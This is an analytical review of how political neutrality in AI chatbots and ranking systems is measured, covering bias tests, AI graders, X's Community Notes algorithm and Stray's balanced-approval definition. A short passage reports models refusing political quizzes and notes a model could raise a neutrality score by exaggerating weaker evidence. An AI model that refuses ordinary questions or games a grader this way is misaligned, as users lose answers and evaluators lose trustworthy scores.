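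| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 43 of 107 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) | 9 of 107 (Grok 4.3) |
| DeepSeek | not tested | 70% (V4 Pro) | 11 of 107 (V4 Pro) |

OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the Post's test and the most neutral in the Swedish one. Both tests used programming interfaces, so the ChatGPT app's instructions probably don't explain the difference. But the tests differed in model version, language, country and task, and the Swedish texts could be far longer than 30 words. Running the Post's questions on one model with limits of 30 and 300 words would show how much length matters.

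The tests also define neutrality differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in both the first and third columns, and its scores there are compatible. A model that argues equally well for whatever the user proposes would score highly on Anthropic's test, but the Swedish classifier would label its texts one-sided. Such a model could still favor the left when a user asks an open question, because mirrored requests specify a side, unlike the Post's questions. *NewsBench* avoids part of this confusion by having separate rules for requested arguments and questions about values.

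Even the direction of Grok's bias can change with the questions, which a single score would hide. The company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Grok's biased answers mostly favored the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini favored the left. In the Post's test, Grok gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones. But on trans rights it took only the right-leaning side, which fits the Swedish results on legal gender.

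### Choosing the issues and counting refusals

An average score depends on which issues the test includes. Anthropic gives its 150 topics equal weight, though it suggests that an ideal test might weight them by their importance to the public. OpenAI drew its topics from US party platforms and cultural issues. The Post's questions included whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Only Gemini offered an argument in favor. The other models probably did not show a left-wing bias by omitting one, since many conservatives also oppose wars of conquest.

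Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test in which Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly refused to answer political quizzes. The refusals kept the quizzes from assigning them a position, but gave users no information. Refusals were less common in the tests of realistic requests, ranging from nearly zero for Grok to 9% for Llama 4 in Anthropic's test and making up 0.9% of the usable texts in the Swedish one.

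An overall refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refuses one side more often. Anthropic's paired comparison should catch one-sided refusals, because an answer and a refusal aren't equally helpful. In a test without pairs, an auditor has to count each side's refusals separately.

### AI models as graders

Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude, OpenAI used GPT-5 to grade GPT-5, and the Swedish study used one Gemini model to classify texts from another. Human graders would be slower and might not be more consistent. In Anthropic's checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of even-handedness ratings, while people in a similar exercise agreed on 85%.

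As in the browser audit, chance could explain much of the agreement. The six models' average score was about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Two AI graders may also agree because they make the same mistake. If both learned from similar text to treat a progressive term as the ordinary one, both would miss the slant.

The graders also judged even-handedness differently, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex instead of doing the task, or in which one side's argument was noticeably more persuasive. Claude marked such pairs as failures. The disagreement affected Llama 4's score most.

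Checks against human judgment are still limited. The Post's reporter labeled the answers by hand, and an AI model agreed with 98% of those labels, but this doesn't show that conservatives and liberals would have chosen the same labels. Bruinsma and colleagues had prepared 540 texts for two people to classify but hadn't finished that check when they published.

### What users perceive as slanted

Another approach is to ask the public, as the Dartmouth and Stanford researchers who wrote the Post's questions had done earlier, when they showed answers from older models to a representative sample of 10,000 Americans. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and a small change to the prompt produced more neutral answers that more users trusted. Andrew Hall, one of the researchers, told the Post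 that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their party.

Letting readers judge neutrality means that developers don't define it themselves. The researcher Jonathan Stray has based a definition of neutrality on approval from both sides. But readers may not know whether an answer is accurate. If a model correctly rejects a popular false claim, people who believe it may call the answer slanted. A developer that trained only for perceived neutrality could produce a model that makes false claims sound debatable.

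### When the evidence isn't equal

Mirrored requests can deserve different answers. Suppose one user asks what research shows that humans have caused most of the recent global warming, and another asks what research shows that natural changes caused it. The first user should get much stronger evidence. Anthropic's test includes questions about what research supports a position, and its grader checks whether the evidence in both answers is similarly strong. On a topic like this, a model could raise its score by exaggerating the weaker case or leaving out some of the stronger one.

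The Decoder makes a related objection to the Post's test. It argues that some right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a both-sides answer on those issues would create false balance. Fisher and colleagues also warn that the quality of available information can differ between political viewpoints, so a model that represents those viewpoints equally may have to include misinformation.

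Under Anthropic's written standards, Claude should be accurate on every topic and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. OpenAI's standards penalize one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, and don't count factual disagreement with a user as bias. Hall argues that most political questions aren't purely factual, because answering them also requires values. For example, nobody can look up whether to raise taxes on the wealthy the way they can look up the speed of light.

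These replies are correct but incomplete. Someone still has to decide where a consensus exists and which viewpoints are legitimate, and neither company has published a list. It would also help to score the qualities that should be equal in both answers separately from those that may differ. Both users who ask about global warming should get a polite, substantial and accurate answer that takes the question seriously. The strength of the evidence in each answer may differ, depending on the research. On a question of values, such as whether to tax carbon, the grader could also compare how persuasively the model argues for each side.

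### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues think no test could certify a model as fully neutral. They argue that a moderate position is still a political position, that staying out of a dispute helps the stronger side, and that even a model that is neutral on average will sometimes give a biased answer because its outputs vary by chance. Their first argument shows that even a both-sides answer rests on values, such as tolerance. It doesn't rule out the narrower kind of neutrality that Anthropic measures, in which a model writes equally good essays for opposing sides.

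They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality instead. Two of these, refusal and avoidance (giving a related fact instead of an answer), are of little use to someone looking for news. The other six are more relevant to curation. In the definitions below, *M*(*x*) is the model's output for a question *x*.

| Technique | Definition | For a curating system | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable pluralism | *M*(*x*) = all reasonable viewpoints, *y*₁ to *y*ₘ | A summary includes every reasonable position | Long answers and false balance |
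| Output transparency | *M*(*x*) = a viewpoint and a description of its bias | A slanted summary carries a label | The slant can still influence readers |
| Uniform neutrality | *M*(*x* given *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* given *L*), where *K* and *L* are different user details | Readers in liberal and conservative states get the same results | No useful personalization |
| Reflective neutrality | A user with leaning *j* gets model *M*ⱼ | A feed follows the reader's politics | Less contact with opposing views |
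| System transparency | The model comes with a description of its biases | A news app publishes its known leanings | Users may be influenced anyway |
| Neutrality through diversity | The outputs of different models vary by more than *k* | Readers can choose among differently slanted services | Confusion and unequal access |

Fisher and colleagues extend uniform neutrality to the politics of the topic, so that a model treats a question about Trump the same way as one about Obama. This is close to what Anthropic measures. The Post looked for a simple form of reasonable pluralism, with only two sides. The executive order's exception for visible judgments relies on transparency. Fisher and colleagues propose making transparency easier to use with a "political nutrition label" that breaks down a system's biases by type and country.

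The techniques can also conflict. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company would try to make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible, but that personalization was the solution because people mean different things by "neutral". This approach combines a common default with reflective neutrality. The more ChatGPT adapts to each user, the less a test of its default can show about the answers users actually get.

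Fisher and colleagues also tested which techniques models used, including on some questions where the researchers wanted a direct answer. GPT-4o presented several views on 99.3% of questions about political opinions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers thought it should simply have affirmed the right. GPT-4o matched the researchers' preferences best, but it also graded the answers. Two people checked only 15 answers from each set of questions, with 75% agreement. All the models tested are now old.

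Neutrality through diversity depends on how the available systems behave. In the Post's test, all six models gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones. These included Grok and Arya, which their makers promote as alternatives to "woke" AI or as conservative. A reader who switched between models would have found large differences in how often they gave both sides, but no model that favored the right overall.

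## Community Notes and neutrality as approval from both sides

A test with mirrored questions needs a grader, which has usually been an AI model. Another approach is to ask people who disagree, and call an item neutral if both sides approve of it. X, formerly Twitter, uses this kind of approval to decide which fact-checks to show. Jonathan Stray's definition of a neutral AI answer uses the same idea.

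### How X chooses which notes to show

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts on X or add context, and other volunteers rate the notes. Keith Coleman, one of the designers, says in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that COVID was a good test case because the team wanted even people who normally disagree to find a note helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

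A simple majority vote would let the larger side decide. X instead fits a statistical model to the ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The model predicts the rating that person *u* will give note *n* as

*r̂*(*u*, *n*) = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is a general average, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency and *i*ₙ is the note's own score. The last two terms, *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ, are the positions of the rater and the note on an axis that the model learns from the ratings. The model has no information about raters' politics, and places raters close together if they tend to rate the same notes alike. Even so, *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) cites research across 13 countries in which the axis matched the left–right divide.

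The product of the rater's and the note's positions is positive if they are on the same side of the axis and negative if they are on opposite sides. This product accounts for the approval that people give a note because it suits their views, and the note's own score measures the remaining approval. *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the algorithm, sets the threshold for showing a note at 0.40. A note that scores −0.08 or less counts as not helpful, and a note that scores in between needs more ratings. X now also requires, among other conditions, that the note's position be less than 0.5 from the center.

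Suppose 12 raters have position +1 and 4 have position −1, and the general average and everyone's leniency are zero. All 12 raters at +1 approve of note A, and none of the other 4 do. The model fits these ratings exactly if *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 1 and *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 0, so the note's own score, *i*ₙ, is 0.5.

| | Larger side | Smaller side | Overall approval | Own score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
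| Note A | 12 of 12 | 0 of 4 | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 9 of 12 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| Note C | 12 of 12 | 2 of 4 | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Notes A and B are equally popular overall, but B scores higher because a note's own score is the midpoint between the two sides' approval rates, regardless of how many raters each side has. Both notes pass the 0.40 threshold only because the example sets the general average to zero. If the average were 0.3, A would score 0.2 and B would score 0.45, so only B would pass.

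Note C scores as well as note B even though the larger side likes it twice as much as the smaller side does, so the score doesn't require equal approval.

The real model also penalizes large values, and penalizes a note's own score five times as heavily as its position. It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can. The penalty on the score also pulls notes with few ratings closer to zero.

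### Accuracy and the share of notes shown

The best accuracy figure comes from a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, which found 97% of them entirely accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites it, along with a study in which reposts fell 46% after a note appeared. In another study the paper cites, people trusted notes more than generic misinformation labels because notes explain what is wrong with the particular post. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes, so they have an interest in these results. The accuracy figure also covers only medical topics, on which authoritative sources are easier to find than on, say, immigration.

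X showed only 10.85% of the 2.33 million notes that Andreou and Sirivianos analyzed, all of which had at least five ratings. The share was 27.2% for notes about scams, but 7.4% for elections, 6.7% for immigration and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza. *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, argued that the system falls short on misleading election claims, and these figures give that argument some support.

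Many of the missing notes may be wrong or unnecessary. Others have too few ratings, because a note effectively needs 10 to appear and, according to Miller and colleagues, 54% of undecided notes have fewer. A rule that rarely produces notes on divisive subjects could still make false posts on those subjects more believable. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

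### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, though human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 the company's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown. It drafts several notes for a post, discards those it predicts raters won't find helpful, and deletes those that get poor early ratings. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, it was first 60% of the time. The number of notes shown each day, from all writers, rose 86% in about a year.

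Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher on average. In a model that accounted for differences between raters, the AI notes' advantage was about 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale among left-leaning and neutral raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters.

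Even so, X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. The AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. On posts that received both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI ones. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones (0.21 versus 0.18).

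### Stray's definition of a neutral answer

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes that, by default, an AI should answer a controversial question in a way that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective. The same percentage of people on each side should approve of the answer. Stray calls this maximum equal approval.

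Stray rejects two simpler definitions of neutrality. An AI that never changed anyone's political views would have to hide good arguments, and one that stated only true facts could still mislead by leaving some out. He describes his definition as a quantitative version of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, but Wikipedia weighs a view by its support in reliable sources, while Stray counts the people who hold it. A popular belief with little support in reliable sources would get much more space under his rule than under Wikipedia's.

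*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, which Stray wrote with colleagues, states the definition formally. Let *s*₁(*y*) and *s*₂(*y*) be the two sides' approval of answer *y*. First, discard any answer if another does better with one side and at least as well with the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, *P*. The neutral answer is then

*y*\* = the answer in *P* with the smallest |*s*₁(*y*) − *s*₂(*y*)|

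For example, suppose one answer gets 80% approval from the first side and 45% from the second, another gets 66% and 65%, and a third gets 50% from each. The rule eliminates the third answer, despite its equal approval, because the second has higher approval on both sides. The second then beats the first because its gap is 1 point rather than 35. Unlike the Community Notes score, this rule counts inequality against an answer.

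### Testing the definition on 7,434 people

The study took 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, such as abortion and gun control, and adapted ten questions about each from posts on Reddit. Five AI models answered in their usual way. GPT also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph for each side and a sentence acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Each of the 7,434 participants stated their position on four issues and rated one answer per issue, without knowing which model had written it.

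| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, usual | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. People approved of it only slightly less than they did of an answer that took their side, although on abortion conservatives' approval fell by 26%. Grok's usual answers had almost equal approval from both sides, but they were on the Pareto frontier for only one issue. On the other 19, another answer got more approval from one side without getting less from the other.

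This is also why Stray and his colleagues prefer approval to perceived slant, the measure used in Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). People may see no slant in a model's refusal to answer even if nobody approves of it.

Less encouragingly, participants on average rated an answer that took their own side at least as fair as the balanced one. So to find out whether its assistant is neutral, a company has to ask people on both sides if it seems fair and compare the results, rather than ask only satisfied users.

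The 2026 study carries out only part of the research plan in Stray's *Politically Neutral AI* (2025). The plan also called for questions with factual answers, a test of whether better arguments were what persuaded people, and an open, automated evaluation that anyone could run on any model. The study covers only questions of value, doesn't measure persuasion, and leaves automation for future work.

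### Ranking feeds by cross-group approval

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried a related idea on social media in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They recruited 9,386 Americans to install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Participants got either their normal feed or one of five alternatives. One alternative, Diverse Approval, replaced posts about politics and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both average Democrats and average Republicans would find valuable, interesting and engaging.

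Taken together, the five alternatives slightly reduced hostility between the parties, narrowing the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. But Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that only two of the alternatives had a statistically significant effect on their own, and Diverse Approval wasn't one of them. The trial was too small to rank the five against each other, so it doesn't show that Diverse Approval failed. Participants also reported a slightly worse experience on the platforms.

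Another weakness is that the feed relied on a language model to predict what Republicans and Democrats would like. Posts could appear without approval from actual members of either party, so the feed was only as balanced as the predictions were accurate.

### When both sides are wrong

Approval from both sides doesn't make a claim true. Suppose most raters on the left and right wrongly believe that foreign aid takes up a quarter of the US budget. A note repeating that figure could easily pass, and a note correcting it could fail.

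X has a partial remedy, described in *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a change to the system's documentation. A note faces a higher threshold if "incorrect" ratings are surprisingly common among people the model predicted were unlikely to give them. This helps only if some raters know the right figure.

Stray replies that each side will object to the other's misleading arguments, which should push answers toward accuracy. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* presents this as a hypothesis. It is plausible for errors that favor one side, because the other side has a reason to look for them, but not for errors that both sides share.

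The definition also risks false balance on factual questions. Stray suggests that an assistant should give the best arguments for a flat Earth if the user believes in one, in the hope that the arguments for a round Earth will be more convincing. The earlier experiments on balanced reporting give some reason to doubt this, because readers who saw both sides often underestimated how far experts agreed. A developer could reduce the problem by first removing inaccurate answers and then using approval to choose among the rest, but somebody would have to judge accuracy by a standard other than approval.

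### Which groups have to approve

Suppose an answer about rent control gets 70% approval from both Democrats and Republicans, but 90% from tenants and 50% from landlords. It is neutral between the parties but not between tenants and landlords. Phillips-Brown's newspaper had the same problem, since it could be neutral between candidates or between parties but not both.

Stray and his colleagues divide people by their position on the issue itself rather than by party. This matters because, in their data, some opinions, such as those on labor unions and the death penalty, followed the liberal–conservative divide only loosely. But they use one survey question per issue, which forces everyone onto one of two sides. Someone who would allow abortion only in the first 12 weeks has to decide whether that means "legal" or "illegal" in most cases.

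They suggest that future studies could use computers to find the groups. A method that selects *k* positions to represent a population can guarantee a place to any group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population and has sufficiently similar views. With four positions, the threshold is 25%, so a group of 10% could be left out. Someone still has to choose *k* and decide how similar the views must be. Stray thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* warns that people with more access to AI developers could have too much influence over such choices.

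Another criticism is that equal treatment preserves existing inequalities of power. Stray and his colleagues reply that minorities often have less power, and equal approval gives a small group as much weight as a large one. They add that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. Giving groups equal weight doesn't always help the weaker side, though. Landlords are usually fewer than their tenants, so equal weight would increase each landlord's influence over the answer.

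### Disagreements outside the main divide

Community Notes models disagreement along only one axis, and Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one is enough. They fitted a two-axis version of the model to 212.9 million ratings and interpret the second axis as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. On ratings the model hadn't seen, adding the second axis reduced its average error by 6%, while adding a third made almost no difference.

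The second axis reflects more than the subject of a note. Raters' positions on it, learned from eight other topics, helped predict how they would rate notes about COVID and Ukraine. The evidence that the axis measures trust in institutions is weaker, and comes mainly from which topics have extreme positions on it.

How much a note divides raters on the second axis is closely related to whether X shows it. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided the left from the right. X showed 71.5% of those that were least divisive on the second axis and 11.7% of those that were most divisive on it.

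The rarely shown notes had low scores even in the two-axis model, so adding an axis without changing the rule wouldn't get them shown. Some may simply be less helpful, so showing them rarely doesn't prove that X is hiding good notes. But the one-axis model doesn't capture that people at one end of the second axis liked them. X could require agreement across both divides, which would mean even fewer notes, or accept agreement across either one, which would mean more, including some that people who distrust institutions would see as propaganda.

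Small language communities have a different problem, which is a shortage of raters. X showed 7.8% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of notes overall. But Greek notes typically get about half as many ratings, and after adjusting for this, Andreou and Sirivianos put the Greek rate at 11.7%. The rule itself seems to treat Greek notes about as well as others.

### Coordinated raters

Requiring approval from both sides gives each side something like a veto, which organized groups can exploit. In the example of 16 raters, if two of note B's three supporters on the smaller side change their ratings to "not helpful", the note's own score falls from 0.75 to 0.5. If two supporters on the larger side did the same, it would fall only to about 0.67.

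An article by the Tow Center in Columbia Journalism Review describes an apparent case of coordinated rating. A note disputing a post's claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine gained "helpful" status about three hours after the post went up. The Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later it lost that status. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, but the Tow Center found at least 20 other such appeals by this channel and another one. In simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters could suppress many of the notes they targeted if enough raters took part and they misrated often enough, while the notes they didn't target were largely unaffected.

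X filters out raters with poor records. It can also delay a note for up to three extra hours to collect more ratings if its software predicts the note will lose its "helpful" status. Such a delay probably wouldn't have helped with the Kennedy note, which lasted about a day.

Surveys of AI answers are harder to flood, because the researchers choose who takes part. But participants who understood Stray's rule could still manipulate it. Suppose a balanced answer gets 66% approval from the first side and 65% from the second, while an answer friendlier to the first side gets 72% and 55%. If enough people on the first side withhold approval from the balanced answer to lower their side's figure to 40%, its gap grows to 25 points, and the friendlier answer wins with a gap of 17.

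## One query answered under each conception of neutrality

Suppose a city is considering a charge for driving into its center, and a resident asks an AI assistant, "Should the city adopt a congestion charge?" The assistant retrieves ten articles. Six favor the charge, three oppose it and one is undecided. Two of the six favorable articles come from outlets that fail the assistant's reliability rule. In a survey, 40% of residents support the charge, 50% oppose it and 10% are undecided. The assistant's answer is limited to 400 words.

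### Four ways to divide the answer

The simplest form of viewpoint neutrality gives each side half the space and the undecided none. A source-based rule can instead divide the space by number of articles, with 6/10 for favorable articles, 3/10 for opposed and 1/10 for undecided. If the assistant applies its reliability rule first, four favorable articles, three opposed and one undecided remain, and the shares become 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The assistant could also set the shares by public opinion.

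| Rule | For | Against | Undecided | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal viewpoints | 50% | 50% | 0% | 200 / 200 / 0 |
| Proportion of sources | 60% | 30% | 10% | 240 / 120 / 40 |
| Proportion of reliable sources | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 200 / 150 / 50 |
| Proportion of residents | 40% | 50% | 10% | 160 / 200 / 40 |

Opponents get between 120 and 200 words depending on the rule, so each side has a reason to prefer some rules over others. An auditor has to measure every share, because supporters get 200 words under both the equal viewpoints rule and the reliability rule, so their share alone can't show which one the assistant followed.

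Applying each rule requires further choices. If "try it for a year first" counts as a position, the equal-viewpoints rule gives each of the three positions a third of the space. If the undecided article presents both sides' arguments equally, the assistant could split that article's 10% between them, making the proportional split 65% to 35%. The result also depends on which articles are in the pool. One side could gain space just by publishing more, as with the partisan sites in chatbots' election answers, and a reliability rule like Wikipedia's may itself be slanted.

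An auditor can check a proportional split without assigning every sentence to a side. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) uses a measure called Equal Coverage. For each article, software estimates the probability that each sentence of the summary covers it, then averages those probabilities. The score is the average distance between each group's average coverage and the average for all the articles. Suppose coverage averages 0.5 for the six favorable articles, 0.3 for the three opposed and 0.4 for the undecided one. The overall average is 0.43, the distances are 0.07, 0.13 and 0.03, and the score is about 0.08. A score of zero means that every group's articles got the same coverage on average. Despite the measure's name, that is a proportional split, because six articles then get twice as much coverage in total as three.

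### Why a procedural rule fixes no split

Suppose the assistant must ignore whether a publisher advertises, as Britain's fair ranking rule requires of Google. An auditor tests this by relabeling one of the ten publishers from "advertiser" to "non-advertiser". The split stays the same under all four ways of dividing the answer, so all four pass. An assistant that summarized only the newest article would also pass, even if it gave one side all 400 words.

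Excluding a factor removes one possible reason for a split but doesn't provide another. Phillips-Brown similarly concluded that relevance can't determine a ranking until someone has weighted its dimensions. Applying one rule to everybody doesn't guarantee equal results either, as the dispute over Gmail's spam filter showed.

If viewpoint is also an excluded factor, the assistant can't sort the articles into sides and give each side half the space. It could still give equal space to every article, which would produce the 60/30/10 split, or to every reliable article, which would produce 50/37.5/12.5. Excluding viewpoint therefore conflicts with giving each side equal space, unless the articles already divide equally.

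### What cross-group approval would select

Approval from both sides is a test of a finished answer, so the only way to find out which split passes is to ask people. Suppose the assistant writes one answer for each of the four splits, and a survey finds these approval rates, which are invented for illustration.

| Split of the answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
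| 50 / 50 / 0 | 68% | 66% | 2 points |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 74% | 48% | 26 points |
| 50 / 37.5 / 12.5 | 70% | 57% | 13 points |
| 40 / 50 / 10 | 60% | 69% | 9 points |

All four answers are on the Pareto frontier, so Stray's definition selects the one with the smallest gap, which has equal shares.

But suppose the assistant rewrites the 60/30/10 answer to open with the opponents' main concern, the cost to low-paid workers who have to drive. If 72% of supporters and 71% of opponents approve of the new version, it wins, even though opponents still get only 120 words. Which arguments the answer includes and how it words them can matter more than how much space each side gets.

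The size of each group doesn't matter under this definition. If opposition rose from 50% to 70% of residents, a rule that divided space by residents' views would give opponents more of it, but approval rates within each group might not change. Undecided residents belong to neither side, so their approval isn't counted. Adding a minimum level of approval, much as X does for Community Notes, could leave the assistant with nothing to show, since none of the original four answers gets, for example, 70% approval from both sides.

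### When the evidence is one-sided

The resident then asks, "Does the charge reduce traffic?" Here the research agrees that it does. *Quantifying responses to changes in the jurisdiction of a congestion charge*, a study of London, reports that every earlier study it reviews found significantly less traffic where a charge began. Traffic entering London's zone fell by 18%. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) describes full-scale schemes in six cities and concludes that charges have consistently cut traffic, though the size and persistence of the effect vary.

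New York's congestion charge began in January 2025. The MTA, the transit agency that runs it, reports in *ICYMI* (2026) that 11% fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (2026) estimates that hourly traffic inside the zone fell by 40% to 45%, but says the true effect may be closer to the 20% seen in Stockholm. Nine alternative versions of the analysis also showed a fall. The research covers few places, however. What Works Growth's *Congestion charging Evidence review* found only 12 studies that met its criteria, five of them about London.

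Suppose all six favorable articles say that charges reduce traffic. Two of the three opposed articles agree but object to the cost, the third denies that traffic falls, and the undecided article doesn't discuss it. Suppose also that 55% of residents expect less traffic and 45% don't.

| Rule | Traffic falls | Traffic doesn't fall |
|---|---|---|
| Equal viewpoints | 50% | 50% |
| Proportion of sources (8 to 1) | 89% | 11% |
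| Proportion of reliable sources (6 to 1) | 86% | 14% |
| Proportion of residents | 55% | 45% |

Giving viewpoints equal weight produces false balance, and following residents' views does nearly as badly. The reliability rule does slightly worse than a plain count of the articles because the two outlets it removes happen to be right on this point. An assistant that treated each article's position on the charge as its position on traffic would also make mistakes, because two of the articles against the charge accept that it cuts traffic.

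Approval from both sides wouldn't necessarily prevent the error. Opponents may prefer an answer in which the effect is described as doubtful, and if supporters tolerate that answer, it could be chosen. A procedural rule wouldn't prevent the error either, because an assistant could give everyone the same wrong answer without considering any excluded factor.

Under a standard like Ofcom's due impartiality, the assistant should say that charges reduce traffic inside the zone and be tentative about real uncertainties, such as the size of the effect and what happens to traffic elsewhere. MTA figures show 7.4% less traffic on the Cross Bronx Expressway, outside the zone, while *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* warns that drivers may shift to nearby toll-free crossings. The assistant should also mention that the 11% figure comes from the agency that collects the charges.

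*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that none of three models shifted toward false balance when users expressed skepticism about science. Llama instead used roughly three times as much language asserting a scientific consensus.

### When the rules agree

Let *f*, *a* and *u* be the numbers of articles for, against and undecided, and let *f*′, *a*′ and *u*′ be the numbers of each that pass the reliability rule. Each pair below agrees exactly when its condition holds.

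- Equal viewpoints and proportion of sources: *f* = *a* and *u* = 0.
- Equal viewpoints and proportion of reliable sources: *f*′ = *a*′ and *u*′ = 0.
- Proportion of sources and proportion of reliable sources: the reliability rule removes the same fraction of each group. The example has only one undecided article, which must either stay or go, so the two rules agree only if all ten articles pass.
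- Proportion of sources and proportion of residents: the articles divide in the same way as the residents. Here that would take four articles for, five against and one undecided.
- Equal viewpoints and proportion of residents: half the residents are for, half are against and nobody is undecided.

No condition on the articles or the survey of opinion guarantees that cross-group approval will select a particular split.

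Some measures of tone and outcome also conflict. A summary can't both be neutral in tone and preserve its source's stance unless the source is neutral. In the spam-filter example, equal precision generally conflicts with equal error rates when one party's mail is unwanted more often than the other's. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi found that no family of models scored well on all five of their measures for news summaries. This is partly because some of the measures require different things.

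### How labels, topics and graders change the result

Somebody has to label the articles, choose the questions and grade the answers. Even a reliability label can depend partly on an outlet's political lean. In *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) examined how that service calculates an outlet's credibility. It awards up to four points for factual reporting and up to three for lack of bias, then adjusts the total for traffic, age and press freedom. A young outlet in a free country with a "high" factual rating and medium traffic gets four points before the bias score, three for factual reporting and one for traffic. It ends up with high credibility if it is rated "least biased", which adds three points, but only medium credibility if it leans clearly left or right, which adds one.

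This could explain the two excluded articles in the example. If the assistant accepts only high-credibility outlets, it might drop two outlets for their politics. Supporters' share of the answer would then fall from 60% to 50%, even though nobody had found more errors in those outlets' reporting.

Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using the service altogether, which may go too far for ratings of political slant. *Structuring Quantitative Image Analysis with Object Prominence* (2024) had people score 15 articles from each of several outlets, and the averages correlated at 0.92 with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings and 0.95 with those of Ad Fontes Media. But a high correlation means only that the scales put outlets in a similar order. The center can still fall in a different place on each scale, which changes how many outlets count as left or right.

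Labeling outlets gives different results from labeling articles. In the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, 10 of the 15 outlets lean left or right, so about two-thirds of the articles would count as slanted if labeled by outlet. When GPT-5.2 rated the articles' text instead, it classified 8,381 of 13,777 (61%) as neutral.

Missing labels can matter just as much. In *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024), only 40.8% of outlets had a political label, even after a language model had filled some gaps, but those outlets supplied 72% of the search results. If an auditor couldn't label three of the ten congestion-charge articles, the apparent share in favor could be anywhere from 43% (3 of 7) to 86% (6 of 7), depending on which three.

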